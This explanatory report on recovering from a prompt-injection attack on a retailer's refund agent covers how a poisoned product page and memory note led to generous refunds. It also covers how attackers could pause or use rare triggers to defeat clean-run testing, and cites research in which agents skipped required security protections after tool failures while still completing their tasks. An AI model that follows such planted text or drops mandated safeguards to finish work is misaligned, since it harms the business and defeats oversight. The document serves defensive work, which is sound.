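In 39 of the 50 runs where the agent dropped a protection after a failure, it still completed its task, so the result looked like a success. It is equally worrying that agents skipped a required protection in a third of the runs with no failures (first row). Models differed widely. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 runs in which the protection service failed, while GPT-4.1 mini ignored them from the start in 25 of 36.

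Clearer error messages didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, agents went ahead in 68 runs after receiving digitally signed evidence that the protection was missing. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, dropped protections in 7 of 36 runs after one failure, but in 20 of 36 when the service could fail three times.

Ma and colleagues propose a safeguard called ARGUS, which works outside the model in three steps:

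1. It keeps a list of conditions for each sensitive action, such as a scan of the exact file the agent wants to upload. A failed tool can't remove a condition.
2. When the agent proposes another way to finish the task, ARGUS tries the plan on a copy and rejects it if any condition would be unmet.
3. It checks the conditions again immediately before the real action, in case the file or the agent's permission has changed.

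In a separate test, agents lost a protection 97 times in the 288 runs without ARGUS and never in the 576 runs with it, so the true rate with ARGUS is probably below about 0.5%. Blocking alone left many tasks unfinished. When services failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with simple blocking and 21 of 33 when ARGUS also suggested a safe alternative.

The researchers also ran scripted tests that included payments. A version of ARGUS that didn't recheck permissions allowed all 112 actions that relied on outdated permissions, while a version that rechecked them refused all 112. But ARGUS protects only actions that pass through it, so a tool that someone forgot to connect would be unprotected.

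If the warehouse records are unavailable after the restart, the retailer's agent might give store credit through another tool. Every tool that can give away money should therefore hold the payment when it can't check those records. The team can test this by disconnecting the records before customers depend on the tools.

### A staged return

CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack, then restoring service in phases with closer monitoring and leadership approval at important points. It gives no number of clean runs or acceptable failure rate, so each company has to set its own. The retailer could use these stages:

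| Stage | What the agent does | When to stop | Who approves the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Decides the 608 recorded requests again, with the clean page and memory and with its tools disconnected | 24 or more generous decisions, or an attempt to use a tool the request doesn't need | Security lead |
| Reduced mode, 2 days | Decides live requests in the affected line, with a person approving each payment and no email, address changes or notes | One decision that staff trace to hostile text | Incident commander |
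| Small share, 15 days | Pays refunds within policy in the affected line, while the tool holds generous ones | One such decision, 14 generous decisions in 24 hours, or a failed safeguard | Head of refunds |
| Full service | Uses its normal tools in every line, with daily caps on generous refunds | A line or the whole company reaches its cap | Incident commander |

The affected line already runs in reduced mode, but those two days should start only when the cleanup ends. The line handles 1% of the company's requests, so it can also serve as the small share. The hold on generous refunds in other lines can end sooner, once the log search has found no other poisoned page and the daily caps are in place. Each extra day of that hold costs about $1,600 in reviews.

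The replay should produce about 12 generous decisions at the normal rate of 2%, or about 122 with the hijack. At the normal rate, a count of 24 or more would happen by chance less than once in 500 replays, so 24 is a reasonable point at which to stop and investigate.

The replay should also test memory over several sessions. *Bad Memory* (2026) tests an agent, gives it an ordinary task and then tests it again. The agent may rewrite its notes during the task, which can preserve or strengthen hostile text. The retailer's agent can't save notes yet, so the retailer should run this sequence on a copy that can.

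Finally, the team should use an isolated copy of the system to replay the requests with the poisoned page. The model may still choose too many generous refunds, but the test passes if the refund tool holds them all.

Anyone on the response team should be able to stop a stage, but only the named approver should start one. The head of refunds approves the small share because the refunds department will bear any losses.

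### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the agent completes n runs and none of them is hijacked. If the true hijack rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The two clean hours on Monday covered about 17 requests. They rule out a rate above roughly 18%, which is about the strength of the original hijack, but a weaker remnant could easily have gone unnoticed. Stricter limits take much longer:

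| Upper limit on the hijack rate | Clean runs needed | Days of the affected line's traffic | Possible loss in that line per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1.5 | $120 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15 | $12 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 150 | $1.20 |

A limit of 0.1% is reasonable for the affected line, but the same rate across the company would mean 20 bad refunds a day and a loss of $1,200. If a problem could affect every request, as a note in shared memory could, the company can test for it on every request, and 3,000 arrive in less than four hours. Requests from other lines don't help test the poisoned page, because the agent doesn't read that page when handling them.

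The team can't establish that 3,000 runs were clean by counting refunds. About 60 of them would normally end in a generous refund, with a standard deviation of about 8. A hijack rate of 0.1% would add only three, too few to stand out from normal variation. Someone therefore has to review each generous refund, which costs about $240 for all 60, and rerun the doubtful cases without the product page.

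The runs also have to differ from one another. Replaying the same 608 requests five times gives 3,040 runs but little evidence about other kinds of requests. The team should restart the count after changing the model or making a new repair, because earlier runs tested a different system. If a run is hijacked, the team should find the cause and restart the count from zero instead of adding a few more days.

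### Why an attacker can defeat the test, and what helps

The calculation treats hijacks as accidents that happen at a steady rate. It works for remnants of the old attack, such as a forgotten note that still affects some refunds. But an attacker can stop when the test begins and return on day 16 with new text on another page, so fifteen clean days may mean only that nobody attacked. Hostile text can also be triggered only by something rare, such as a particular product or date, that never comes up during the test.

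An attacker can also keep trying. If each new text has a 0.1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 1,000 independent texts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). It is therefore worth having staff or an outside firm attack the agent with new texts, though they can't cover everything a patient attacker might try.

Structural changes help because they limit what the agent can do even when an injection succeeds, and they don't depend on recognising the attacker's wording. According to the survey, systems such as CaMeL and FIDES separate the agent's plan from the data it reads and restrict how untrusted content can influence its tools. Others, such as Progent, narrow each tool's permissions.

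The retailer could apply the same idea by having the refund tool take return terms only from the policy database. A false 365-day return period on a product page would then not change what the tool pays automatically. New notes could also record their source, and the tool could block any payment that relies on a note from a product page. The policy database would need strict editing controls because it would become the obvious next target.

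Some free text has to stay, because the agent needs customers' explanations to grant exceptions. Having people review all 400 exceptions a day permanently would cost the retailer $584,000 a year, about as much as a hijack the size of the original one would cost if it ran for 270 days a year. The daily cap, which would hold the loss from a new hijack to about $750 a day, is a better permanent control for the affected line.
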